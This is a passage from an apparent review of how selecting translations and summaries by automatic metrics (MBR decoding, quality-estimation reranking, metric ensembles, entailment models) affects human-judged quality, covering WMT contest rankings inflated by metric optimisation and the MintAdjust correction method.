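Learned metrics may also deduct too little for a small mistake that changes the meaning. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a report on machine translation for 1,600 languages, finds fair overall agreement between automatic scores and human ratings. But when only the key word of a sentence is wrong, the metrics often give a much higher score than the human rating would justify, because nearly everything else is right. Selecting from a large pool by such a metric will tend to pick these sentences if they're otherwise well written.

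### Averaging ranks

The broad ensemble lowered the error score in all six language pairs, though the gain from Chinese was very small. It works as follows:

1. For each metric, rank all 128 candidates from 0 (best) to 127 (worst).
2. For each candidate, average its ranks over the metrics.
3. Deliver the candidate with the lowest average rank.

Suppose three metrics rank four candidates. Candidate A has ranks 0, 3 and 3, and candidate B has ranks 1, 1 and 0. The first metric alone would choose A, but B has the better average rank, 0.67 against 2. Using ranks avoids the problem that metrics have different scales, but it ignores how large the differences in score are. Kovacs and colleagues also computed ensembles that use the median or the worst rank instead of the average.

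The broad ensemble includes MetricX, MetricX-QE, COMET22, BLEURT, four lexical metrics and YiSi, which compares words using numerical representations of their meaning. Kovacs and colleagues limited this version to metrics whose licences allow commercial use. They added specialised versions of COMET for African and Indian languages.

An ensemble of metrics helps to the extent that their errors differ. In the worked example with sixteen candidates, selecting by one metric improved true quality by 1.25. Selecting by the average of ten such metrics would improve it by 1.42 if their errors had a covariance of 0.5, and by 1.69 if their errors were unrelated. Adding more metrics of the same kind soon stops helping, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

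The ratings fit this account. Filtering by MetricX-QE and then applying MBR decoding with MetricX, a closely related metric, scored 1.53, no better than greedy decoding. Removing the lexical metrics from the broad ensemble made almost no difference, so the useful variety seems to have come from the remaining metrics. In the seller example, low scores from COMET22 and other metrics in the ensemble were enough to prevent the wrong translation from being chosen.

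Held-out scores improved as well. The ensemble without lexical metrics contains no XCOMET or CometKiwi model, yet the translations it chose scored 85.8 on XCOMET-XXL, slightly higher than those chosen by any single metric outside these two families.

Because every reference-based member adds computation to MBR decoding, Kovacs and colleagues also tried a two-stage ensemble. They used reference-free metrics to cut the pool to 32 candidates, then chose among those by MBR decoding with a varied set of learned metrics. The raters gave this version 1.27, the same score as the full ensemble.

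### Studies in which selection did help

Earlier human evaluations had been more favourable to single metrics. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, sampled 1,000 translations per sentence from an English–German model with 375 million parameters. Professional translators gave the beam-search output an MQM error score of 2.03. MBR decoding scored 1.57 with one version of BLEURT and 1.66 with another, both significant improvements.

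The same study has two less favourable results. Human raters scored translations from 0 to 6, with higher scores better. Reranking by COMET-QE scored 4.05, below beam search at 4.47 and MBR decoding with BLEURT at 4.67. Some of the reranked translations had little to do with the source sentence, because QE reranking, unlike MBR decoding, does not penalise a candidate that resembles none of the others. Freitag and colleagues then repeated MBR decoding with a smaller model of 93 million parameters. BLEURT rose slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5, but the human rating fell from 4.31 to 3.55. MBR decoding takes both its candidates and its stand-ins for the reference from the generator, so a weak generator makes both worse.

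Two years before the Gemini experiment, human ratings in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* had already supported combining several metrics. Reranking by COMET-QE alone lowered the ratings, given on a scale from 1 to 5, on all four datasets, not just English–Russian, though by only 0.01 on one. A reranker that combined four reference-free metrics with the model's own probability, using weights tuned to COMET, beat the baseline on all four. The gains were 0.22 and 0.13 with two small models, but only 0.05 and 0.03 with two large ones. MBR decoding with COMET alone helped significantly with the small models but not with the large ones.

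Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable recent result in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*. They generated up to 1,024 translations with Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, chose among them with CometKiwi22, and evaluated the choices with other metrics. The table below shows how the largest model's results changed on English–Chinese. MetricX scores are negated so that higher is better in every column, and Remedy is another learned metric.

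| Candidates | BLEU | chrF++ | Remedy | MetricX | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.6 | 34.0 | 67.33 | −2.53 | 77.33 |
| 8 | 40.9 | 34.5 | 67.96 | −2.27 | 79.46 |
| 1,024 | 40.6 | 34.5 | 68.04 | −2.14 | 80.90 |

Four bilingual annotators then rated English–Japanese translations of 50 segments for each model size, on a scale from 0 to 100. Selecting from 1,024 candidates raised the average rating at every size. It rose from 45.7 to 62.2 for the smallest model (3 billion parameters) and from 69.4 to 74.6 for the largest (72 billion). The human reference scored 73.5.

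### Why the results differ

The difference in baselines probably explains much of the disagreement. Tan and colleagues compared the selected translation with one random sample, which is usually easier to improve on than the greedy output that Kovacs and colleagues used. Both results would make sense if translations selected by a single metric are better than an ordinary sample but only about as good as greedy output, though neither study includes the comparison that would confirm this. The word-overlap scores are consistent with this explanation, since they fell sharply against greedy decoding in the Gemini grid but barely changed against a random sample on English–Chinese.

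Freitag and colleagues also compared their results with a strong baseline, beam search, so a weak baseline can't explain the earlier successes. Kovacs and colleagues point instead to better generators. They think past gains came mostly from fluency and style, which have little room to improve in Gemini's greedy translations, so the accuracy errors that selection introduces now matter more. The older error counts partly support this. Among major errors from English into German, MBR decoding with BLEURT reduced terminology errors from 151 to 98 and awkward style from 66 to 46. But mistranslations also fell from 70 to 58 and omissions from 18 to 7, so some of the earlier gains came from better accuracy.

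In the other studies, too, the gains shrink as generators improve. In the ratings by Tan and colleagues, the improvement was 16.5 points for the smallest model and 5.2 for the largest. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 50 segments per model size.

To save computing time, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Quit While You're Ahead*, generate candidates eight at a time and stop when the best score has almost stopped changing. One version stops QE reranking after about 60 candidates on average instead of 512. Comparing the early stop with the full pool shows how stronger selection by the target metric, CometKiwi22, affects the other metrics, without a greedy or random baseline. GEMBA scores a translation by the errors a language model lists in it, and values closer to zero are better.

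| Generator and pool | CometKiwi22 | chrF++ | XCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, early stop | 0.8067 | 40.72 | 0.7464 | 5.25 | −8.10 |
| Qwen3, 512 | 0.8223 | 39.61 | 0.7585 | 4.96 | −7.91 |
| TranslateGemma, early stop | 0.8295 | 44.57 | 0.8534 | 3.17 | −2.98 |
| TranslateGemma, 512 | 0.8376 | 43.59 | 0.8570 | 3.14 | −3.12 |
| Hy-MT2, early stop | 0.8290 | 48.77 | 0.8814 | 2.98 | −2.03 |
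| Hy-MT2, 512 | 0.8366 | 47.67 | 0.8801 | 2.98 | −2.37 |

The larger pool improved XCOMET, MetricX and GEMBA scores for Qwen3, a general model and the weakest translator of the three. For the two translation specialists, XCOMET and MetricX barely changed and GEMBA got worse. All three models lost about one point of chrF++, so some of the loss of word overlap comes from the selection itself and not from the switch away from greedy decoding.

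These figures are from the 2024 test set of WMT, the yearly machine translation conference whose test sets most of these studies use. On the harder 2025 test set, GEMBA scores improved with the larger pool for TranslateGemma and got worse only for Hy-MT2. The study supports the idea that good generators gain less from selection, but can't confirm it because it has no human ratings.

The selection rule also matters. In studies by Freitag et al. and Kovacs et al., human raters rated translations chosen by QE reranking with a single metric worse than those chosen by MBR decoding. With Hy-MT2 on the 2024 test set, MBR decoding with COMET22 also gave a better GEMBA score than QE reranking with CometKiwi22 (−1.79 against −2.37).

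Kovacs and colleagues had people evaluate far more segments than Tan and colleagues did, but with only one rater for each translation. Their significant results, such as the gain from the ensemble, deserve more weight than the small differences between single metrics.

### Whether a fall in word overlap is a real loss

A developer might argue that translations whose chrF score drops by seven points after selection are no worse, since correct paraphrases also get lower scores on lexical metrics.

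When Freitag and colleagues chose translations by the newer version of BLEURT, BLEU fell from 34.3 to 25.4, but translators found fewer errors. A second professional translation had about a fifth as many errors as beam search output, yet it scored lower on BLEU, with 31.5 when measured against the first professional translation. Choosing by YiSi left BLEU almost unchanged at 34.2, but the error score rose from 2.03 to 2.45. Lexical metrics such as BLEU reward the most common wording, and the translation model assigned the BLEURT choices far lower probability.

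References have also become a less reliable standard of quality. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined human MQM ratings from WMT, where raters had judged the reference alongside the machine translations. A human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Across the three years, 19% to 87% of reference segments had at least one marked error, depending on the pair. The Gemini ratings show the same shift, with the greedy translation ahead of the reference in five of the six pairs.

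It's less clear how much flawed references distort the scores. Kim and colleagues took 288 English–German segments for which one of two human translations had no marked errors, and scored that translation with the other as the reference. Its chrF averaged 59.9 when the reference was also clean and 52.2 when it was flawed. But CometKiwi, which doesn't use a reference, also scored the translation lower in the second group, so those sentences may have been harder. *In the Blind* (2026), which builds artificial references from machine translations, calls the evidence inconclusive, citing a 2023 study in which poor references made metrics much less reliable and a 2020 study in which reference quality made very little difference.

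Even if the reference is bad, the selected translation may not be better than the greedy one. The Gemini ratings test this directly, because the raters counted errors rather than shared words. Choosing by MetricX or MetricX-QE lowered chrF by seven or eight points and did not improve quality. Choosing by the two-stage ensemble lowered chrF by two points, but the translations had significantly fewer errors than those from greedy decoding. Overlap was a poor measure of translation quality, but the developer's reply would still have been wrong about MetricX-QE, whose choices were worse than the greedy translations.

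For English–Icelandic, lexical metrics revealed a serious failure that learned metrics did not. Most of the Qwen2.5 models that Tan and colleagues used wrote poor Icelandic and sometimes switched to Chinese. As the number of candidates grew, CometKiwi22 increasingly gave its highest scores to those that mixed languages. For one sentence about the oversight of prisons, the top CometKiwi22 score rose from 0.30 with a single candidate to 0.80 with 1,024, and the selected translation was almost entirely in Chinese. All the learned metrics used for evaluation also rose, even though they compared the translations with an Icelandic reference. BLEU and chrF++ fell substantially for every model except the largest.

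Kim and colleagues found a related weakness when they replaced references with translations into a third language. XCOMET-XXL scored a translation higher against the wrong-language reference than against the correct one in 12% of segments, and MetricX did so in 14%. This almost never happened with chrF.

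## Translation contests in which systems had used the scoring metric

In WMT's yearly translation contest, teams can choose their outputs with the same metrics that later score them. Teams translate a new test set, the organisers compute automatic scores, and professional annotators then rate many of the same translations. If a system ranks far higher on the automatic scores than with the annotators, choosing outputs with those metrics may have raised its automatic rank. The contest gives weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because the systems also differ in many other ways.

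### The 2024 contest

The translation company Unbabel entered Tower, a model with 70 billion parameters, and chose its outputs by MBR decoding with COMET. Tower came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs. The annotators placed it among the winners in 8, as Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general chat model, won in 9. (Systems can share first place if the ratings don't clearly separate them.)

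Kocmi and colleagues, who organise the contest, think Tower's automatic scores were inflated because the ranking used the same metric, COMET, as Tower did. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Tower's developer, Unbabel, reports that the overlap was looser, because the ranking combined MetricX-XL with CometKiwi-XL, a reference-free relative of the COMET model Tower had used. If so, Tower had not used either of the ranking's metrics, and they still put it first where the annotators did not.

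Tower was nevertheless the best system that any team submitted. The contest doesn't show whether MBR decoding made its translations better or worse, because the organisers had no version of Tower without it.

### The 2025 contest

A year later, the organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that their automatic ranking might favour systems that rerank their outputs by quality estimation or MBR decoding. They tried to limit the problem by combining five scores: MetricX, XCOMET-XL, CometKiwi-XL, and ratings from two language models, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A. They took each system's difference from the median on each score, divided it by the difference between the best score and the 25th percentile, and averaged the five results.

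The judges were meant to offset the advantage of reranking, but some teams had already used that judging method as a reward model. The other three scores, which made up 60% of the average, came from the kind of learned metrics that teams use to rerank.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, ranked first on automatic metrics in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri, where it ranked 21st out of 35. For that pair the organisers used only chrF++, because nobody had established that the other metrics work for Bhojpuri. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model did considerably worse than the top systems when human annotators judged the translations. Its best human rank was between first and third, in English–Korean, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won 14 pairs in the human evaluation.

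The table compares the two rankings for four other systems. The automatic ranking includes only the systems that annotators also rated (18 for Egyptian Arabic and 19 for Czech). A range of places means that the annotators' ratings could not separate the system from its neighbours.

| System | Target language (from English) | Reported use of reranking | Automatic place | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
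| Command A | Egyptian Arabic | None | 15 | 3 |
| IRB-MT | Egyptian Arabic | None | 17 | 7 |
| CommandR7B | Egyptian Arabic | None | 18 | 11–14 |
| CommandA-WMT | Czech | MBR decoding | 3 | 5–6 |

Each row shows the pair in which that system had its best human rank, so the first three rows exaggerate how much annotators generally raised such systems. The last row is stronger evidence because CommandA-WMT fell even in its best pair.

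CommandA-WMT is a preference-tuned version of Command A that uses MBR decoding. In Egyptian Arabic, the automatic ranking put it ten places above the original model. The annotators must have ranked it below the original, which they placed third, because they never ranked it higher than 5–6 in any language pair. All three learned metrics ranked the tuned version higher and put the original between 15th and 17th. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, ranked the original higher, as the annotators did, and put it joint third.

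This may partly reflect how badly the learned metrics handle a spoken dialect. In Czech, the tuned version did better on all five scores, including GPT-4.1's. The comparison also can't separate the effect of MBR decoding from that of the tuning.

Laniqo, a smaller system that used both MBR decoding and quality estimation, had the second-highest XCOMET score of all systems in Czech. Both language-model judges gave it the lowest score of the 19 systems that annotators rated. Its best human rank in any language pair was 12–17.

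Reranking and inflated scores do not always occur together, though. Algharb used both methods too, and annotators ranked it first in English–Chinese. Shy-hunyuan-MT, the most conspicuously overrated system, reported preference tuning but no reranking. Training can also inflate scores, and the organisers' preliminary report noted that teams had used it to optimise some models for the ranking's metrics.

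### The 2026 contest

The 2025 automatic ranking had also helped decide which systems the annotators would see. WMT (2026) ended this practice and promised human evaluation for every system except obvious outliers. It also decided not to release preliminary automatic results, so there is no direct 2026 equivalent of the Tower and Shy-hunyuan-MT comparisons.

WMT also runs a yearly test of the metrics themselves, and the Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reproduces some of the 2026 results. The middle column of the table below shows how well the difference between two translations' metric scores tracks the difference between their human scores. The last column gives soft pairwise accuracy, which is 1 if the metric ranks every pair of systems as the raters do and with the same confidence.

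| Metric | Single translations | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| COMET22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| CometKiwi22 | 0.426 | 0.724 |

chrF ranked systems better than any of the three COMET models, although a year earlier the organisers had described its close relative chrF++ as correlating poorly with human judgments. This is what one would expect if many teams had optimised their systems for the COMET family. But the test also differed from earlier ones in other ways, such as new languages and extra instructions for the translator, so the scores alone can't establish the cause.

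Some teams have moved on to language-model judges for selection as well. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, first tested metrics and judges against human ratings from 2025. They took eight translations, each by a different system, for each of about 200 English paragraphs and checked how often each metric or judge picked the one with the highest human rating. In English–Chinese, CometKiwi23-XXL picked it 14.1% of the time, barely more than the 12.5% expected from a random choice. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which compared the translations two at a time, picked it 20.2% of the time in English–Chinese and 36% in English–Russian.

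The learned metrics may have done so badly partly because some of these systems had already been optimised for them, leaving mostly high-scoring translations that the metrics can't distinguish. For their own entry, Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash choose among successive translations by two language models. Evaluating that entry with Gemini 3.6 Flash would repeat the Tower problem, because the model giving the scores would be closely related to the one that chose the translations.

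### Metric interference in one translation system

Contest results mix the effect of the metric with every other difference between systems. Pombal and colleagues isolated the metric's effect by changing only how one system chose its outputs. They use the term "metric interference" when developers improve and evaluate a system with the same metric or related ones. Interference is direct if developers use the metric to choose outputs and indirect if the metric influences the model's training.

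For direct interference they used Tower-v2-7B, a smaller version of the contest model. It produced 20 candidates for each sentence of WMT's 2023 test set by epsilon sampling, and they chose among these by MBR decoding with four metrics in turn. The baseline was greedy decoding. Here are the English–Chinese results (lower is better for MetricX only):

| Chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX | chrF | BLEU |
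|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (greedy) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 | 43.45 | 43.97 |
| BLEU | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 1.43 | 42.99 | 44.34 |

According to an earlier calibration against human preferences, when one system scores more than one COMET point above another, people should prefer it more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues consider that too optimistic here, because the translations had been chosen using the same metric.

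The drop in chrF and BLEU is the most dependable result. Selecting outputs by COMET lowered both in all four language pairs tested, although chrF fell by only about one point outside English–Chinese. The small drop in BLEURT for English–Chinese is much less dependable. It almost disappeared with 50 candidates or the 70-billion-parameter model, and BLEURT rose in the other three pairs.

Choosing translations by BLEU slightly lowered the BLEU score. Greedy translations already share many words with the reference, as in the fourteen-metric grid, and 20 samples were too few to beat them. With 50 candidates, BLEU rose to 45.49.

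### A third of the sentences

Pombal and colleagues looked at how COMET and chrF changed on each English–Chinese sentence, because averages don't show whether a metric is slightly off everywhere or badly off in some places. They first compared the greedy outputs of the 70-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models, where the improvement doesn't come from selection by a metric. For more than 70% of sentences, the same translation scored higher on both COMET and chrF.

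They then compared the small model's COMET-selected translations with its greedy ones. The two metrics still agreed for about 63% of sentences. For about 33%, COMET scored the selected translation higher and chrF scored the greedy one higher, and for about 4% the reverse was true. The metrics disagreed only moderately more often than before, but in nearly all of these disagreements COMET now gave the selected translation the higher score.

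Pombal and colleagues repeated the analysis with human scores from the 2024 contest, because a disagreement with chrF doesn't prove that COMET is wrong. They took Tower, which had used COMET, and GPT-4, which had not, and compared each with four other systems that had not used COMET. COMET's scores for Tower were out of line with the annotators' scores, as they had been with chrF. This is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison, because Tower and GPT-4 differ in more than their use of COMET, but it has the advantage of using human judgments of translation quality.

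### Why a related metric is also distorted

The usual precaution is to select with one metric and evaluate with another. To test this, Pombal and colleagues selected translations with BLEURT and again compared their COMET and chrF scores. The COMET scores were still too high relative to chrF, though less so than after selection with COMET. BLEURT and COMET are both neural networks trained on similar data, so they are likely to share errors.

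However, the size of the distortion is uncertain. COMET's average fell slightly, from 87.22 to 87.06, when outputs were selected with BLEURT, and it looks inflated only because chrF fell much more. If some of the fall in chrF came from harmless rewording, COMET was less distorted than it appears.

Across different translations of the same English sentence, COMET had a correlation of 0.75 with BLEURT, 0.67 with chrF and 0.56 with CometKiwi. These correlations suggest that choosing by COMET should have raised chrF more than CometKiwi, but chrF fell and CometKiwi rose. The greedy baseline's high word overlap probably explains part of this. The correlations may also come from a more varied set of translations than one system's 20 candidates, and two metrics can rank systems similarly but rank one system's outputs differently.

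### Language models as judges

Pombal and colleagues also used two language-model judges to choose among Chinese-to-English translations. Prometheus 2 is a 7-billion-parameter model trained to evaluate other models' answers, and InstructScore is trained to explain errors in a text. Higher is better in every column.

| Chosen by | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
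| Nothing (greedy) | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| COMET | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
| Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

Selecting by either judge raised that judge's score a lot and the other judge's slightly, but lowered COMET and chrF. Selecting by COMET raised both judges' scores a little. A developer who switched from COMET to one of these judges would have had the same problem and possibly worse translations, though there are no human ratings to check whether they were worse. Both judges are far weaker than the models that teams used for this job in 2026.

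### Filtering training data by a metric

A metric can also influence a system through its training data. Developers often collect millions of translated sentences from the web and train on those with the highest scores from a quality-estimation metric. Pombal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small general language model, on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. They chose the pairs either at random or by the highest scores from CometKiwi, XCOMET or MetricX. The sets chosen with different metrics had almost no pairs in common.

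Filtering web data by CometKiwi improved all nine evaluation scores over random data in all four language pairs. In English–Chinese, CometKiwi rose from 67.79 to 72.99, COMET from 76.78 to 79.28 and chrF from 24.36 to 26.57. Lexical metrics such as chrF had fallen when COMET picked the outputs, so their rise here is good evidence of a real gain, although random web data is a weak baseline.

Pombal and colleagues conclude that metrics give better scores to systems trained on data those metrics selected, which holds for English–Chinese but not in general. In both pairs into English, the system trained on data selected by CometKiwi had the best score on every metric, including XCOMET and MetricX. From German into English, training on data selected by MetricX worsened the MetricX score from 4.60 to 5.56.

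In English–German, filtering the data with XCOMET raised the system's XCOMET score from 62.34 to 64.91, but its COMET score fell from 69.34 to 65.46 and its chrF score from 50.75 to 39.61.

The milder interference makes sense because the metric is used only to judge the training examples, not to filter the trained model's own translations. A kind of mistake that the metric overrates therefore affects the results only if the model learns it from the data, whereas MBR decoding uses the metric to pick a high-scoring translation for every test sentence.

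### MintAdjust

Pombal and colleagues propose to correct the score of the metric that did the choosing rather than discard it. Their method, MintAdjust, predicts what that metric would normally give a translation, judging by the scores of other metrics. For Tower and COMET it works like this:

1. Take translations that no metric has chosen, such as Tower's greedy outputs.
2. Score each of them with COMET and with chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX.
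3. Train a random forest, an average of many small decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four.
4. Compute those four scores for every translation in the contest and feed them to the random forest.
5. Use the predicted COMET score in place of the real one, and average it over each system's translations.

If COMET scores a translation too high and the other four metrics don't, the prediction leaves out the excess. The method needs no human ratings for training.

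They tested MintAdjust on the 2024 contest, using only comparisons between Tower and another system. The table gives soft pairwise accuracy against the annotators' judgments, averaged over the 11 language pairs. The strong rivals are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. AutoRank is the contest's way of combining metrics, applied here to the four metrics that MintAdjust uses.

| Method | All rivals | Strong rivals |
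|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| AutoRank | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MintAdjust did better than AutoRank, especially against strong rivals. Uncorrected COMET also did better than AutoRank. MintAdjust's lead over COMET was negligible across all rivals and small for strong ones, and about 60% of the lead for strong rivals came from one language pair, Japanese–Chinese. On single translations, MintAdjust was slightly ahead of COMET for strong rivals (0.455 against 0.446) and level with it overall.

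The correction changes little in the results for individual languages. Against strong rivals in English–Czech, MintAdjust scored 0.996 and chrF 0.019. In Japanese–Chinese, MintAdjust scored 0.266 and chrF 0.788. Figures like these suggest that the learned metrics nearly always ranked Tower above its rival and chrF nearly always ranked it below, so each was right only where the annotators agreed with it. MintAdjust gave similar rankings to the learned metrics, including their wrong ones in Japanese–Chinese.

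The likely reason is shared error, since three of the four inputs are learned metrics and their inflated scores raise the random forest's predictions. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that a large, varied set of metrics will reduce the bias. They also note that lexical metrics may be biased in the opposite direction. MintAdjust also discards real improvements that only COMET detects. To use the method, the evaluator has to know which metric a system used, and competitors may not disclose this.

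The choice of input metrics mattered more than the correction. With only reference-based metrics as inputs, MintAdjust reached 0.851 for all rivals. But a version of AutoRank that rescales and averages the scores of individual translations reached 0.846 with the same inputs, well above the original MintAdjust. The best variant, trained on the outputs of all the other systems, reached 0.866. Pombal and colleagues found this variant by comparing many on the same human ratings, so the optimiser's curse applies to that figure too.

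## Summaries chosen for factual consistency or for relevance

A summary should make only claims that its source article supports, a property researchers call factual consistency, factuality or faithfulness. Unlike a translation, it has to leave out most of its source, so it should also keep the main points, which researchers call relevance. They usually measure relevance by overlap with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

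Most of the experiments use two collections of English news articles. CNN/DailyMail has reference summaries of several sentences that reuse much of the article's wording. XSum, which uses BBC articles, has one-sentence reference summaries that paraphrase heavily.

### Reranking by entailment

In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) first asked crowd workers to check 100 summaries from each of three systems. The workers found errors in 8%, 26% and 25% of the summaries, respectively. The system with the fewest errors also had the lowest ROUGE-1 score (39.5, against 40.9 and 41.5), an early sign that a higher ROUGE score might not mean fewer errors.

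To reduce the errors, they reranked candidate summaries with entailment models. Such a model takes two sentences and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first. For an article D and a summary with sentences s₁ to sₙ, the score is

score = (1/n) × Σⱼ max over d in D of N(d, sⱼ),

where N(d, s) is the estimated probability that article sentence d entails summary sentence s. Each summary sentence gets the probability from the article sentence that supports it best, because one supporting sentence is enough. The score then averages over the summary, because every sentence in it should have support. A summary of two sentences whose best matches are 0.9 and 0.3 scores 0.6.

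For the first test, crowd workers labelled five candidate summaries for each of 200 articles. For 107 articles, the five included both a correct and an incorrect summary, so the choice mattered. Falke and colleagues compared five entailment models on these articles, the newest of which was BERT, a pre-trained language model.

| Chosen by | Incorrect summaries | Articles improved | Articles worsened |
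|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search order | 42.1% | – | – |
| Random choice | 50.7% | 16 | 26 |
| DA | 51.4% | 13 | 23 |
| SSE | 45.8% | 18 | 22 |
| ESIM | 39.3% | 23 | 20 |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 24 | 20 |
| BERT | 28.0% | 25 | 10 |

Only BERT clearly helped. If the summaries of the 35 articles it affected had each been equally likely to get better or worse, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The small gains from ESIM and InferSent could easily be luck. Random choice did worse than beam search, so a metric is only worth using if it improves on the generator's own ranking, which DA did not.

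Accuracy on the usual entailment benchmarks was a poor predictor of these results. SSE scored higher than InferSent on the benchmark they shared (73.7% against 70.3%) but was worse at choosing summaries. One article reported that a house built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection the day after he died. All five models gave a probability of at least 96% to the false summary sentence that the house "was built for inspection", and only BERT gave a higher probability to the correct alternative.

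The second test used 100 new articles and all 100 candidates from beam search. The fine-tuned BERT model wasn't available for it, so Falke and colleagues used ESIM. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%, with 11 articles improved and 14 worsened. If each of those 25 changes had been a coin toss, a gap of three or more would appear about 69% of the time. The result is therefore not evidence that ESIM helps or harms, and it doesn't show how BERT would have performed.

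### Four factuality metrics that barely agree

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, cited that rise of three points as a reason to choose summaries with dedicated factuality metrics instead. Three articles are too few to support that. Their own experiment is more informative, because they selected summaries by each of four metrics in turn and scored the results on all four. BS-Fact measures how closely the summary's words match words in the article, using numerical representations of their meaning. FactCC is a classifier trained to detect inconsistent summaries. DAE checks the grammatical relations in each sentence, such as who did what to whom, and reports an error rate. QuestEval generates questions and compares the answers found in the summary with those found in the article.

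These are the results for XSum, where the summarisation model BART supplied ten beam-search candidates per article. Lower is better for DAE only.

| Chosen by | BS-Fact | FactCC | DAE | QuestEval | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (top beam) | 89.45 | 22.97 | 63.49 | 37.05 | 37.11 |
| BS-Fact | 90.15 | 22.10 | 56.33 | 37.98 | 36.46 |
| FactCC | 89.44 | 41.93 | 63.47 | 37.01 | 36.98 |
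| DAE | 89.54 | 23.27 | 50.82 | 37.28 | 36.94 |
| QuestEval | 89.61 | 23.07 | 60.35 | 41.17 | 36.36 |
| All four combined | 89.79 | 40.11 | 51.48 | 40.10 | 36.42 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that choosing summaries by one metric generally improves the others, but FactCC is a clear exception. Choosing by FactCC raised its own score by 19 points and left the other three metrics unchanged, and choosing by any of those three hardly changed the FactCC score. Gains did partly carry over among the other three. Choosing by BS-Fact, for instance, produced 57% of the DAE improvement that came from choosing by DAE. Choosing by DAE produced only 13% of the BS-Fact improvement that came from choosing by BS-Fact, perhaps because DAE passes or fails a one-sentence summary as a whole, which leaves many candidates tied.

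The metrics may agree so little because each correlates only weakly with human judgments. On XSum summaries, the correlations with human ratings of factuality were 0.07 for FactCC, 0.03 for DAE, 0.20 for BS-Fact and 0.16 for QuestEval. If two metrics correlate with quality at 0.07 and 0.20 and have unrelated errors, their correlation with each other is the product, 0.014, so metrics that are all meant to measure factuality can be almost uncorrelated. On CNN/DailyMail the correlations with human ratings were higher, between 0.21 and 0.38, but choosing summaries by QuestEval still lowered FactCC from 84.2 to 82.8.

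The last row uses a weighted sum of the four metrics, with weights fitted to human judgments. Selecting by this sum scored nearly as well on each metric as selecting by that metric alone. This is weak evidence, because the sum includes all four metrics. The human ratings are better evidence. Annotators found no factual error in 43.5% of the top-beam summaries for 200 XSum articles and in 49.5% of those chosen by the weighted sum, a gain of 12 summaries. The standard error is about 5 percentage points if the two sets are treated as independent samples, so the improvement is plausible but not certain. On CNN/DailyMail, 98% of the top-beam summaries were already free of factual errors, and selection added half a percentage point.

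Annotators also picked the most and least informative of five summaries for each article. Each method's score was the percentage of times its summary was picked as most informative minus the percentage of times it was picked as least informative. Choosing by the weighted sum lowered this score from 8.5 to −2.8 on CNN/DailyMail and from 1.8 to 1.0 on XSum. The CNN/DailyMail summaries were already factual, so this selection seems to have made them less informative for little gain in factuality, though the annotators agreed with each other only weakly.

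ROUGE-L fell by 0.69 on XSum but rose by 0.09 on CNN/DailyMail and by 0.08 on WikiHow, a collection of how-to articles. The difference is probably due to the reference summaries. Earlier research had found that more than 70% of the XSum references contain claims the article doesn't support, so a summary that avoids such claims shares fewer words with those references. Wan and colleagues also used BS-Fact to steer beam search during generation. The resulting summaries had lower ROUGE-L scores than those from ordinary beam search on both news datasets, but annotators rated them the most informative of all, at 31.0 on CNN/DailyMail and 17.7 on XSum.

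### The effect of the candidate pool

The gain in scores on a second factuality metric also depends on where the candidate summaries come from. In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) chose summaries with FENICE and evaluated them with FIZZ and other metrics. FENICE and FIZZ both split a summary into separate claims and use an entailment model to check each claim against the article. FIZZ splits the text much more finely than FENICE, which usually finds three to six claims.

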